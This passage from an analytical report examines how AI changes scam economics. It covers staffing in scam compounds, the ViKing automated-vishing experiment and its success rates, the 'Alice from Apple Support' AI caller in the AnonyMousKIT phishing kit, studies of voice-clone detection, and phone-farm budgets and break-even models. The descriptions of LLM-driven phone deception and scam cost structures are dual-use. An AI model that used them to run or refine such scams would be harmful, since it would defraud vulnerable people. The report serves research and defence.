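The IOM also describes recruitment advertisements aimed at people with strong English and a college education. A compound that left all its English conversations to AI would have little reason to be so selective. Good English is still useful for checking AI drafts or speaking to victims.

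### How AI can increase the demand for workers

Software that makes each worker faster also makes each worker more profitable. A compound owner who can still find new victims therefore has a reason to acquire more workers.

Suppose a worker brings *q* victims a month to the point where senior staff take over. The operation makes an average of *v* from each victim, after the costs of the later stages, and spends *c* a month on keeping the worker. The worker then adds

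*q* × *v* − *c*

to the month's profit. If AI translation and drafting raise *q*, the worker adds more.

Whether the owner should expand depends on what limits the business. If each of the Myanmar division's 260 Hook and Line workers delivered one victim a month and AI raised this to 1.5, the division would have 390 victims ready for the Sinker each month instead of 260. If its senior staff could deal with only 260 victims, it would need only about 173 workers and could get rid of the rest. If it could train more senior staff, it could profitably keep all 260 workers and look for more.

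No one has published figures showing which case is more common. But the way managers treat workers suggests that they want more victims. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes a man trafficked to a centre in Myanmar who had to write to many victims and was ordered to win each one's love within four days. The software that Huber demonstrated enforces daily contact targets. Managers whose senior staff already had more victims than they could handle would have little reason to push workers this hard.

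Replacing a worker with a bot saves the owner money only if the bot delivers equally lucrative victims for less than the worker's cost per victim, *c*/*q*. Suppose a worker costs $600 a month to keep, and AI tools raise the number of victims the worker delivers from 1 to 1.5 a month. The cost per victim falls from $600 to $400, ignoring the small cost of the tools. So the tools that help workers also lower the price that a fully automated system has to beat. But falling model prices make bots cheaper too, and at some point bots could cost less per victim than workers.

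### What would count as replacement

A drop in the number of workers would not by itself show that AI was replacing them, because raids can also reduce headcount. A few other measurements would better distinguish between the two causes.

| Measurement | If AI mainly assists workers | If AI replaces workers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent without a person's approval | Mostly in the Hook | Most messages, including those weeks into the Line |
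| Staff mix | Hook and Line workers remain the large majority | Senior and technical staff make up a growing share |
| Recruitment where there have been no raids | Steady or rising | Falling while the scams' takings hold up |
| Fees paid for recruits | Steady or rising | Falling |

The staff mix may be the easiest to check, because Gressel and colleagues have already measured it. If researchers mapped similar divisions today and found that Hook and Line workers made up 50% of the staff rather than 87%, Santos's claim would look much stronger. Message records would be even more conclusive. Police could look for them on seized computers, and chat software suppliers may also have some.

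All of these measurements cover only operations that have workers. Someone who runs a scam alone with a chatbot holds no captives, so researchers have no survivors to interview and the IOM has nobody to help. The interviews and the UN figures are therefore good reasons to doubt that compounds are emptying, but they don't measure how many scammers now work without staff. To find out, investigators would have to trace a large sample of scam accounts back to the people behind them.

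Official statistics will also be slow to show any change inside the compounds. UNODC published its figures for 2024 at the end of November 2026, so at the same pace a fall in trafficking during 2026 would not appear until late 2028.

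## AI voices in scam calls

HUMAN's July report covers devices and written messages, so the claim that AI makes scam calls cheaper needs separate evidence. In principle, automation could save more labour on calls than on text, because a worker in a scam compound can keep dozens of chats going at once but can talk to only one victim at a time by phone. Software that can hold a phone conversation can talk to many victims at once.

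### How an automated call works

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built such a system to see how people would respond to it. Vishing, short for voice phishing, means tricking people over the phone into revealing information or sending money. The system, ViKing, combined commercial services, and each turn of a conversation went through the same steps:

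1. The telephone service passes on the sound of the person's voice.
2. Speech recognition turns the sound into text and detects when the person has stopped talking.
3. An LLM receives the conversation so far, with a description of the character it is playing and what it is trying to obtain, and writes a reply.
4. Speech synthesis turns the reply into sound, which the person hears over the phone.

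Meanwhile the person hears silence. If the software waits for a time *e* to be sure that the person has finished, and recognition, the model's reply and speech synthesis take *r*, *m* and *s*, the pause lasts

*e* + *r* + *m* + *s*

Faster models shorten the last three. The wait, *e*, is harder to shorten because people pause while speaking. If the software waits too briefly, it interrupts, and if it waits too long, it seems slow. When people spelled out a password or read out a long number with irregular gaps, ViKing often treated the first part as the whole answer and cut in, so they had to repeat themselves.

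A long pause or a badly timed interruption can therefore be a sign of an automated caller, but it is weak evidence because bad connections also cause delays and human callers also interrupt.

### Clones, generic voices and robocalls

Voice-cloning software takes a recording of a particular person and can then speak any text in a similar voice. A few seconds of speech are enough, according to the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand Than Human Voices* (2026). A generic AI voice, which doesn't imitate anyone the victim knows, suits a caller who poses as a bank clerk or as an online girlfriend whom the victim has never heard speak.

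An ordinary robocall plays the same recording to everyone who answers, so it can't hold a conversation, but the recording can use a cloned voice. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes a January 2024 robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A magician made the audio for $150, using a service that offers cloning for as little as $5 a month. Unlike that robocall, ViKing could answer questions, but it used ready-made voices instead of imitating a real person.

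Cloning a relative's voice is harder to do on a large scale than using one generic voice for every call, because the scammer needs a recording of the right person for each family.

### How often AI callers get information

Figueiredo and colleagues recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant received public and confidential information about the company and then took three phone calls. Two callers made harmless requests. The third pretended, for example, to be an IT specialist who needed the secretary's password. The participants didn't know that the callers were software or that one would try to trick them.

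ViKing obtained the confidential information from 124 of the 240 participants (52%). It got the chief executive's direct phone number in 61% of attempts, the secretary's social security number in 50% and the password in 44%. Warnings made a larger difference than the type of information. The researchers tested four groups of 60 people and gave each group a stronger warning than the one before.

| Instructions to the group | Participants who disclosed |
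|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 (77%) |
| Secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 (58%) |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 23 (38%) |
| A stronger reminder, and news that phone callers had already deceived the company | 20 (33%) |

These rates are probably higher than a criminal could expect. Participants had agreed to answer the phone, and their role was to help callers. The secrets were invented, so participants lost nothing by giving them away. On the other hand, ViKing ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which far more capable models have since replaced. The experiment had no human callers, so it can't show whether ViKing did better or worse than a person with the same story.

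Each success cost between $0.50 with the least wary group and $1.16 with the most wary, which works out to about 38 cents per participant in both groups. Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 48 did not flatly refuse to share it. They offered to pass the caller to a colleague or suggested emailing the company, and the bot hung up.

### AnonyMousKIT and "Alice from Apple Support"

The most detailed evidence of criminals using AI callers comes from AnonyMousKIT, a phishing service for people who deal in stolen iPhones. Apple's Activation Lock ties a phone to its owner's account, and a thief who can't remove the lock can usually sell the phone only for parts. AnonyMousKIT tries to trick the owner into giving up the account login. *Exposing AnonyMousKIT*, published by the security company SOCRadar in August 2026, explains that a customer enters a stolen phone's details once and can then contact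 its owner in five ways. An AI call costs two credits, an email costs 1.5, and a call that plays a recording costs one. Texts and WhatsApp messages are priced separately.

A programming mistake had left the service's logs open to anyone on the web. SOCRadar found related software on 506 domains under 168 brand names. Logs from 30 installations recorded 6,092 phishing emails and 689 accounts of people who used the WhatsApp tool.

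AI calls were a small part of this business. SOCRadar recovered records of 200 AI calls made between 31 August 2025 and 30 May 2026, or about 22 a month. Of these, 179 went to Brazil. By comparison, AnonyMousKIT's own installation, one of the 30, attempted about 150 emails a month between March and July 2026.

The caller introduces itself as "Alice from Apple Support" in English, Spanish or Portuguese. It asks the owner to confirm that the phone is theirs and to read out the passcode. It then says that someone brought the phone to an Apple store to have the lock removed, and that the store has kept it. Finally, it directs the owner to a link in a text message, which opens a fake Apple page that asks for the account login and the six-digit code that protects the account. The Hacker News' *Fake Apple Support AI Calls Target Stolen-Device Owners* (2026) notes that Apple never asks for a password,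 a passcode or such a code to provide support.

Much of Alice's story is true, which makes the lie easier to believe. The owner has lost a phone of that model and hopes to get it back. The AI provides a voice that speaks the owner's language fluently and is always available.

SOCRadar published one transcript of a successful call. The owner read out the passcode and confirmed that the link had arrived, and SOCRadar writes that the attackers obtained the credentials. However, the software replied after only the first few digits and had to ask for the rest. ViKing had similar trouble with dictated passwords.

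The report doesn't include a count of other successful calls. Of the 200 calls, 100 ended when the owner hung up, 48 ended in silence, 24 went unanswered, and 28 met a busy line or a technical error. Under the script, the AI ends the call once the owner has confirmed the code, but no call in SOCRadar's list ended that way. Some owners may have hung up after giving all the information the scammers wanted, so the 100 could include successes. But the median call lasted 22 seconds, which is too short to get through most of the script.

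The calls can still pay with very few successes. All 200 cost $19.24 in AI fees, or 9.6 cents each. If a proportion *p* of calls succeed, each success costs

$0.096 / *p*

If the only success was the one in the transcript, it cost $19.24, much less than the resale value of a recent iPhone. This is good evidence that AI calls are cheap, but much weaker evidence that they are better than the alternatives, because a recorded call costs the customer half as much and SOCRadar has no results for recorded calls.

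The AI calls stopped at the end of May, but emails continued until late July and people were still using the WhatsApp tool in August. The operators may have found the calls disappointing, or the company that supplied the voice agent may have closed the account. The Hacker News notes that neither SOCRadar nor the supplier has said whether the account is still active.

AnonyMousKIT supports HUMAN's argument that people without technical skill can now rent the tools for a scam, but not the part about phone farms, because these calls went out through internet telephone services.

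### Criminals still hire callers

Some criminals still pay people very well to make scam calls, which suggests that AI callers are not as good as people at every kind of call. In 2026 the security company Flare described "Caller-as-a-Service", a business in which fraudsters hire people to make their calls while others supply the stolen data, scripts and technology. Some of the job posts ask for native English speakers, according to VPN Central's *Caller-as-a-Service Turns Scam Calls Into a Structured Fraud Economy*. According to daily.dev's summary of the research, *Inside Caller-as-a-Service Fraud*, supervisors monitor the work in real time, and pay ranges from a fixed sum, such as $1,000 for each successful call, to a share of the takings.

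Okta's *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* describes the software behind one such business. Managers supervise teams of callers, who dial the targets but can't see the passwords they help to capture or other callers' targets. This presumably makes it harder for callers to steal from their employer and limits what they could tell the police.

Another offer came from a criminal group that targets company IT help desks. *SLH Reportedly Paying $500–$1,000 Per Call to Recruit Women* reports a warning from the security company Dataminr that the group was looking for female voices and supplied the script. An AI voice can sound female, speak like a native and follow a script, so these requirements alone don't explain why the group wanted human callers.

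Cost doesn't explain this either. At AnonyMousKIT's rate, $1,000 would pay for about 10,000 AI calls. A likelier explanation is that good targets are scarce. A clumsy call to a help desk can alert the whole company, whereas AnonyMousKIT loses ten cents when someone in Brazil hangs up. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes a cryptocurrency investor who lost more than $4.7 million to voice phishers. When that much money is at stake, even slightly better odds are worth far more than a caller's fee. The phishers apparently first contacted the investor through Google Assistant, an automated service that can hold a two-way conversation, so expensive scams may also use software for part of the work.

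Job posts can't show how many callers criminals employ or whether the number is falling, but one report describes AI replacing callers. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, who runs the security company Pindrop, told AARP, an American organisation for older people, that his team had eavesdropped on a West African scam call centre for years. In 2024 the voices of 12 familiar employees disappeared, and AI-generated voices replaced them. AARP's article *AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams. Now What?* presents this as AI replacing the staff. That is possible, but the same 12 people could also have been talking through voice-conversion software, which changes how a live speaker sounds. The article gives no detail that would rule this out.

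### What listeners can hear

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people, using two short recordings of each. In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices might be AI. The median listener judged a clone and the real person to be the same speaker 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

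In a second test, 300 other listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) ran three similar experiments with 50 listeners each and included generic AI voices. The table shows how often listeners judged each kind of voice to be human.

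| Experiment | Real voices | Clones | Generic AI voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 67% | 39% | not tested |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices only | 81% | not tested | 41% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 62% | 58% | not tested |
| Lavan and colleagues, both kinds | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Lavan and colleagues' clones were more convincing, probably because the researchers used about four minutes of speech and removed audible flaws. A scammer with one short clip may get results closer to Barrington and colleagues'. Good clones also made listeners doubt real voices. The same real recordings seemed less human when heard among clones (62%) than among generic voices (81%).

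Generic voices like Alice's were easier to spot in these experiments, but not in a smaller one that used scam scripts. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people the first 10 to 15 seconds of 16 invented scam calls. Two generic AI voices read the scripts for half the calls, and two American men read the same scripts for the other half. Listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

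Bhatti and colleagues conclude that people can't tell the voices apart, but guessing would have produced a score near 50%. Listeners scored lower than that, so something misled them. The scripts included "um", pauses and repetitions, which listeners often treated as signs of a human speaker. A volunteer reading a scripted "um" may well sound less natural than software does. Only two volunteers read the scripts, so one stiff performance could have lowered the score considerably. Lavan and colleagues used 40 voices of each kind, so their result is a better guide to generic voices, although they removed breaths and hesitations from the recordings.

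*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review of what a voice can prove about identity, cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which people's average accuracy at detecting fake audio was 62%. That average is based on only eight results and has a wide margin of error.

In all of these experiments except Barrington and colleagues' first test, people were asked to look out for AI. A victim worrying about a stolen phone or a grandson in jail may be too distracted to do so. A phone line may also hide flaws in an AI voice that a clear recording would reveal.

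The listeners also didn't know the people whose voices they heard, which makes the results harder to apply to calls from a supposed relative. A grandmother might notice a difference in her grandson's voice that a stranger would miss. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) came closer to that situation by simulating scam calls that combined a relative's or friend's cloned voice with that person's phone number. The researchers found the combination highly persuasive, and the participants thought it would work especially well in a family emergency. However, the study involved only seven pairs of volunteers, too few to estimate how often such a call would succeed.

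### Suspected and confirmed clones

Nobody appears to have published the share of suspected voice clones that investigators later confirmed. News reports often rely on a relative's impression. In *Her grandson's voice said he was under arrest*, an Ontario woman recalls a 2021 call from a "grandson" who said he needed $9,000 to get out of jail. The voice sounded slightly different, but she agreed to pay, and her family now wonders whether it was a clone. CTV News' *'The voice was almost identical'* describes a call near Montreal in which the supposed grandson switched between English and Italian, as the real one does with his grandmother. The switching suggests the scammers knew something about the family, but it is weaker evidence of cloning, because a clone copies how a person sounds and someone still has to supply the words.

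Human impostors ran this scam long before voice cloning was cheap, and they can sound like the relative by chance. In Barrington and colleagues' test, the median listener mistook two similar-sounding strangers for one person about one time in nine, even though the listeners were calm and attentive. A scammer who phones hundreds of grandparents will reach some whose grandson has a similar voice. Those grandparents are the most likely to pay and to tell a reporter afterwards that the voice was perfect. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* recommends weighing a synthetic voice against natural explanations, including a different speaker, but an investigator without a recording of the call has little to compare.

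Arrests don't necessarily establish whether a scam used AI voices. American prosecutors charged 25 Canadians over a grandparent scam that took more than $21 million, with calls from in and around Montreal between 2021 and June 2024, according to VTDigger's *More than 2 dozen Canadians charged in Vermont in grandparent scam* (2025). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 973* includes the case because the ring "allegedly" used voice cloning, but a ring with call centres could have run the scam with human voices alone. The evidence of AI audio is much firmer for the Biden robocall, because the man who made the recording is known.

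Larger collections of complaints have the same weakness because they rely on what victims report. AARP reports that Microsoft researchers examined 531,000 fraud reports and found that scams victims identified as AI-enabled rose 20-fold between 2023 and 2025. People also heard far more about AI in those years, so they had more reason to suspect it. One man in AARP's article decided that his 30-minute phone interview for a fake job was with a bot partly because the interviewer made no mistakes. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, according to the Senate Aging Committee (2026), and that count also starts with what people report.

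According to the same Microsoft analysis, about 20,400 of the impostor scams reported to AARP's helpline in 2025 involved a fake business or government agency, and only 700 involved a fake family member. Even if every fake family member had used a cloned voice, fake businesses and agencies would have outnumbered them by about 29 to one. A caller posing as a business or agency doesn't need to sound like anyone in particular, so a cheap generic caller like Alice could be useful in far more scams than a clone.

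The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, advises people not to trust the voice of a supposed relative and to call the relative back on a number they know. This works whether the voice is an AI clone or a person doing an impression. It also works when the scammer has faked the relative's number on caller ID, because the return call goes to the real person.

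## What a phone-farm scam costs and what it earns

Elizen and colleagues priced two ways to set up a phone-farm scam. In one, the operators buy a rack of 20 phone boards and do more of the work themselves. In the other, they rent 25 cloud phones and pay for more help.

| Item | Owned farm | Rented farm |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | $1,000 once (20 boards in a rack) | $1,200 a month (25 cloud phones with support) |
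| Home internet addresses | $50 a month (20 addresses) | $80 a month (25 addresses) |
| Opening accounts | $100 a month (SIM cards, managed by hand) | $50 a month (phone number), or $20 per aged account |
| Orchestration software | none listed | $20 a month |
| AI-generated content | $4,000 once (runs on the operator's own equipment) | $40 a month |
| Automated engagement with users | none listed | $600 a month |
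| Chatters | $250 a month | $480 a month |
| General AI use | none listed | $500 a month |
| **One-off total** | **$5,000** | **$0** |
| **Monthly total printed in the report** | **$450** | **$2,970** |
| **Monthly total of the items listed** | **$400** | **$2,970** |

The report contains two small errors. The rented items add up to $2,970, but the headline figure at the top is $2,790, presumably because someone swapped two digits. The owned farm's monthly items add up to $400, not $450. HUMAN's table also leaves unclear which budget includes the $20 for orchestration software. PPC Land puts it in the rented budget, whose total reaches $2,970 only if the software is included. Counting it in both would raise the owned total to $420, still short of $450.

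The cost of phone numbers could change the total much more. The rented budget lists $50 a month "per phone number" but counts it only once. If each of the 25 phones needed its own number at that price, the numbers would cost $1,250 and the whole farm $4,170 a month. An operator who only needs a code to open each account could pay far less, since the Cambridge index put the average American code at 26 cents. The report doesn't explain whether the $50 covers a number or codes.

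Owning the farm becomes cheaper than renting it after two months, when the rented farm has cost $5,940 and the owned one $5,800. After a year the totals are $35,640 and $9,800. But the rented farm's budget includes $1,100 a month for automated engagement and general AI use. The owned farm's budget leaves these out, so its operator must do that work or go without.

Santos writes that it now costs "roughly $450" a month to run an operation that used to require a well-funded criminal enterprise. That figure excludes the $5,000 startup cost. Spreading that cost over a year brings the owned farm to about $817 a month, which is still very little for a criminal business.

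### How much of the money goes to AI

In the rented budget, AI-generated content and general AI use cost $540 a month, or 18% of the total. Human chatters cost $480, or 16%. The phones are the largest item, at 40%. The $600 engagement service may also use AI, which could raise AI's share to as much as 38%.

In the owned budget, chatters are the largest monthly cost, at $250 of the $400. The AI equipment is a one-off cost of $4,000. If it lasts 16 months, it also works out at $250 a month.

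Both budgets therefore include wages for chatters, the people who write to victims, even though Santos describes them as optional. Without them, the rented farm would cost $2,490 a month and the owned farm $150. The report doesn't give the chatters' hours. If one person worked 160 hours for $480, the wage would be $3 an hour, and for $250 it would be $1.56. Labour is cheap at those rates, and insiders at scam compounds considered trafficked labour cheaper than AI.

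HUMAN gives no budget for the same scam before AI, so its figures can't show how much AI has reduced costs. The saving depends on how many people the AI replaces. Replacing one $480 chatter with $540 of AI would add $60 to monthly costs, while replacing ten would save $4,260 a month. HUMAN doesn't state how many conversations either farm can handle, with or without AI.

### How "Lisa" could earn a commission

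The report's one detailed example of how a scammer gets paid is "Lisa", the dating-app account that sent the researchers a link to an established trading platform. The web address contained several codes, which Elizen and colleagues interpret this way:

- an affiliate code identifies who should receive the commission;
- a campaign number records which bot or campaign produced the click;
- a click number ties a sign-up on the platform to one particular chat;
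- a promotional code offers the target a 50% bonus on a deposit.

Elizen and colleagues write that the platform often pays the affiliate 50% to 80% of a target's deposit, plus a referral commission. On a $500 deposit, the affiliate's share would be $250 to $400. The bonus makes the target less hesitant to put in real money.

The tracking codes let the operator compare approaches. If one persona leads to ten deposits and another to none, the operator can stop using the second. Online shops use the same kind of codes to compare advertisements, so the codes don't show whether a person or a bot wrote as "Lisa".

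The commission rate is less certain than the rest of the account. It doesn't appear in the link, and the report gives no source for it. The researchers don't report making a deposit, so they didn't see a commission paid. A platform that paid out 80% of a deposit as commission would have only 20% left to refund a customer who asked for the money back. It could afford this only if it expected most customers to lose their money or deposit more. If the percentage applies to what the platform earns from a customer, rather than to the deposit, the operator would usually receive much less.

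### How many people have to pay

The operator breaks even when income from victims covers the month's costs. Let *C* be the monthly cost, *N* the number of conversations and *R* the operator's average income from each victim who pays. If a share *p* of the conversations leads to payment, the income is *N* × *p* × *R*. The break-even share is therefore

*p* = *C* / (*N* × *R*)

The rented farm, at $2,970 a month, would need 12 paying victims a month to cover its cost if each earned it $250. That is about 1.2% of conversations if the farm holds 1,000 a month. HUMAN provides only the cost. The $250 and the 1,000 conversations are assumptions, although $250 would match a 50% commission on a $500 deposit.

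The next table changes one or two inputs at a time. The $2,764 is the average loss to a cryptocurrency scam in 2025, as estimated by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, and reported by Investment Executive. Using it for *R* assumes the operator keeps everything the victim loses.

| Farm | Monthly cost | Conversations | Income per paying victim | Victims needed | Share of conversations |
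|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | $2,970 | 1,000 | $250 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Rented | $2,970 | 200 | $250 | 12 | 5.9% |
| Rented | $2,970 | 1,000 | $2,764 | 2 | 0.11% |
| Owned, without the upfront cost | $400 | 1,000 | $250 | 2 | 0.16% |
| Owned, with the upfront cost spread over a year | $817 | 1,000 | $250 | 4 | 0.33% |

If AI lets the same farm hold 1,000 conversations instead of 200, the operator still needs 12 victims, but that is only 1.2% of the people contacted instead of 6%. The share who actually pay would probably fall too, because the extra 800 people may be less promising than the first 200. HUMAN doesn't report what share of conversations ends in a payment, so its research doesn't show whether a typical farm makes money.

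### Why cheaper conversations change who is worth contacting

A scammer who can't tell in advance who will pay has to spend time on people who never will. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) models this problem for emails that offer a share of a secret fortune. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence that the scammer has to handle manually.

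Herley calls a person "viable" if the scam would succeed on them. Suppose a share *d* of the population is viable, the scammer makes a net profit *g* from each viable person, and an attempt on anyone else wastes *c*. If the scammer pursues everyone, the average return per person is

*d* × *g* − (1 − *d*) × *c*

This is positive only when

*d* > *c* / (*g* + *c*)

If one person in 100 is viable, the profit from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure. This is the break-even formula in another form. In the rented-farm example, each conversation costs $2.97 and a paying victim brings in $250, so the break-even rate, *c* / (*g* + *c*), is again about 1.2%.

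When pursuing everyone would lose money, the scammer has to choose whom to pursue. Herley assumes that the scammer scores each person based on visible traits, such as where they live or work. Because the scores are imperfect, a scammer who pursues only people with very high scores misses most of the viable targets. A lower cut-off catches more of them but also wastes more effort. Profit is highest at the cut-off where pursuing slightly less promising people would cost as much as it brought in.

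In one of Herley's examples, a scammer given one viable and one non-viable person can tell which is which 90% of the time. The table applies that example to 100,000 people, 1,000 of them viable. Each successful scam brings in $100 before the cost of the conversation.

| | A conversation costs $10 | A conversation costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people pursued | 340 (34%) | 818 (81.8%) |
| Other people pursued | about 1,300 (1.3%) | about 18,000 (18.2%) |
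| Profit | about $17,700 | about $63,000 |

When the cost of a conversation falls from $10 to $1, the scammer finds 2.4 times as many victims and makes about 3.6 times the profit. The scammer also pursues about 14 times as many people without success. The additional victims are people the scammer would have ignored before because they didn't look promising enough to justify spending $10.

Herley used the model to explain why so many of these emails mention Nigeria, a country that many readers associate with scams. On one website that collects scam emails, 51% mentioned it. A more believable story would attract more replies, but many would come from people who became suspicious only after the scammer had spent hours on them. The far-fetched story discourages those people from replying.

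LLMs could make that filter unnecessary. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that the labour of persuading people limits scams more than the number of replies does, and that a language model could do that work. Manish Goregaokar makes a related point in Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc.*: a more sophisticated scam may have become cheap enough to try on people who feel safe because they would never fall for a Nigerian prince.

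How much labour AI saves depends on the type of scam. *Victim as a Service* sorts scams by how long and how deeply the scammer has to engage with each target. Fake lottery wins and parcel fees take very little work per target, so scammers could already send them to huge numbers of people automatically. AI therefore saves less labour in these scams than in romance-baiting.

AI systems also cost money to set up, so they make the most sense for large campaigns. Frank on Fraud (2025) describes research on phishing. The researchers calculated that, even after development costs, AI became more profitable than messages written by people in a campaign aimed at 5,000 people, and could be up to 50 times as profitable for large groups. Phishing doesn't require a long relationship, so those figures can't be applied directly to romance scams.

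Elizen and colleagues describe the dating chatbots on sale as a way to screen out people who are unlikely to pay. This suggests that conversations still cost enough that scammers choose whom to pursue, since screening is worth buying only if the later stages take up something scarce, such as a skilled person's time.

Competition also works against the scammer. Herley's model has only one attacker, but HUMAN predicts that many more people will start scamming. If they all write to the same dating-app users, some of those users will already have lost their money and others will have become wary. Suppose the share of viable people in the example fell from one in 100 to one in 1,000 while the cost of a conversation fell from $10 to $1. The scammer would still have to be nearly as selective as before.

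A newcomer who can afford only a month or two may also run out of money before finding a victim, even though low start-up costs make the business easy to enter. Herley calculates that a scammer who succeeds once in every 1,000 attempts on average has a 36.8% chance of getting nothing from the first 1,000. With HUMAN's rented farm and 1,000 conversations a month, a newcomer who got nothing in the first month would lose $2,970. About one newcomer in seven would get nothing in the first two months and lose $5,940.

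### Costs missing from the budgets

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that the cost of an attack has to include finding victims and turning a successful attack into money. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, for example, so thieves need money mules, who receive the transfer and send the money on in a form the bank can't recall. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits bank fraud of this kind more than the supply of stolen passwords does.

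HUMAN's budgets include nothing for this stage. A romance scammer who persuades a victim to send cryptocurrency avoids some of the problem, because the victim makes the payment and usually can't reverse it. The scammer still has to hide where the money came from and convert it into something spendable, a service that professional launderers offer. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports a Chainalysis estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks. These totals cover all kinds of crime and don't show what the launderers charge.

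If launderers kept 20% of the money, an assumed figure, the operator in the first example would receive $200 per victim instead of $250. The rented farm would then need 15 victims a month to break even instead of 12.

Account bans add another cost. If platforms banned 25 accounts a month and the operator replaced each with an aged account at HUMAN's price of $20, the monthly cost would rise by $500. This and the laundering fee would raise the number of victims needed to 18. The rate of 25 is also an assumption. PPC Land notes that Meta removed more than 408,000 romance-scam accounts in 2024, but the total number of such accounts is unknown, so nobody can work out how long one usually lasts.

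The budgets also leave out electricity and the operator's own time, which could be considerable for the owned farm. Romance-baiting also requires a fake investment platform and people skilled enough to take a victim through the final stage.

An affiliate scam like "Lisa" avoids several of these expenses because the trading platform already exists and the commission reaches the operator as what looks like an ordinary business payment. HUMAN's budget is therefore more realistic for this kind of scam than for the romance-baiting that accounts for the largest losses. However, the operator receives only a share of the money and depends on a company that can refuse to pay.

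### What the loss figures count

HUMAN compares its budgets for a single farm with annual losses of $27.8 billion to romance scams and romance-baiting, a figure it gives without a source. The comparison can't show how much a farm earns, because the losses cover all such scams.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives more clearly defined figures, which cover losses that people reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). For cryptocurrency scams, AMBCrypto's *Crypto scam losses could reach $17B as approval phishing operations scale* gives an estimate, published by Chainalysis in June, that counts payments visible on blockchains, the public records of cryptocurrency transactions.

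| Source | What the figure counts | Complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizen and colleagues | Romance scams and romance-baiting, year and country not stated | not given | $27.8 billion a year |
| AMBCrypto | Cryptocurrency scams of all kinds, 2025 | not applicable | at least $14 billion |
| FBI | All internet crime reported to IC3, 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion |
| FBI | Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.649 billion |
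| FBI | Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929.3 million |
| FBI | All complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893.3 million |
| FBI | Investment fraud complaints that mention AI | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| FBI | Confidence and romance complaints that mention AI | 626 | $19.0 million |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added. HUMAN's figure is about 30 times the FBI's total for romance fraud and a third higher than the FBI's total for all internet crime.

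Part of the gap arises because the FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type. If a victim met someone on a dating app and then lost money on a fake trading platform, the FBI may count the case as investment fraud. The FBI reports $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud and lists dating apps among the places where these scams begin. Even if all those cases had started as romances, adding the romance category would bring the total to only about $8.1 billion. The real amount is lower, because many investment scams start with an advertisement or a message about trading.

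The FBI's figures mainly reflect losses in the United States, and AARP writes that reported losses are probably only a fraction of the real total. Worldwide losses to romance scams could therefore be several times the FBI's figure. But HUMAN's figure of $27.8 billion is about twice what Chainalysis has found for cryptocurrency scams of every kind, and Chainalysis expects its estimate to rise to as much as $17 billion as it identifies more of the scammers' addresses. For HUMAN's figure to be right, victims would have to lose very large sums through bank transfers, cash and other payments, or through cryptocurrency addresses that Chainalysis hasn't identified. That is possible, but nobody can check the figure without a source.

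The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not the scammer used AI. The category therefore misses cases in which the victim never suspected a chatbot and so didn't mention one. It could also include scams that used no AI, such as a fake investment in an AI company. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* notes that 2025 was the first year in which the FBI reported AI separately, so the figures can't show a trend yet.

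Only 2.7% of romance complaints mentioned AI, and those complaints accounted for 2.0% of the losses. This is a poor measure of how often romance scammers use AI, because well-written messages give victims little reason to suspect it. The category also includes calls from supposed relatives in distress, so some of the 626 complaints are about voice cloning rather than written conversations.

The average loss per romance complaint to the FBI was about $40,100, enough to rent the farm for more than 13 months. People aged 60 and over accounted for 44% of these complaints and 63% of the losses, an average of about $57,300 each. These averages would be a poor choice for *R* in the break-even formula, since people who lose a few hundred dollars may be less likely to contact the FBI. But a scammer who can take this much from one victim might accept a very low success rate.

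### Do scams that use AI earn more?

Chainalysis compared scam operations whose cryptocurrency payments linked them to sellers of AI tools with operations that had no such links. The linked operations took in an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* describes scams with AI links as 4.5 times "more profitable", but the figure compares revenue. Scams that take in more money may also spend more on staff, advertising and laundering.

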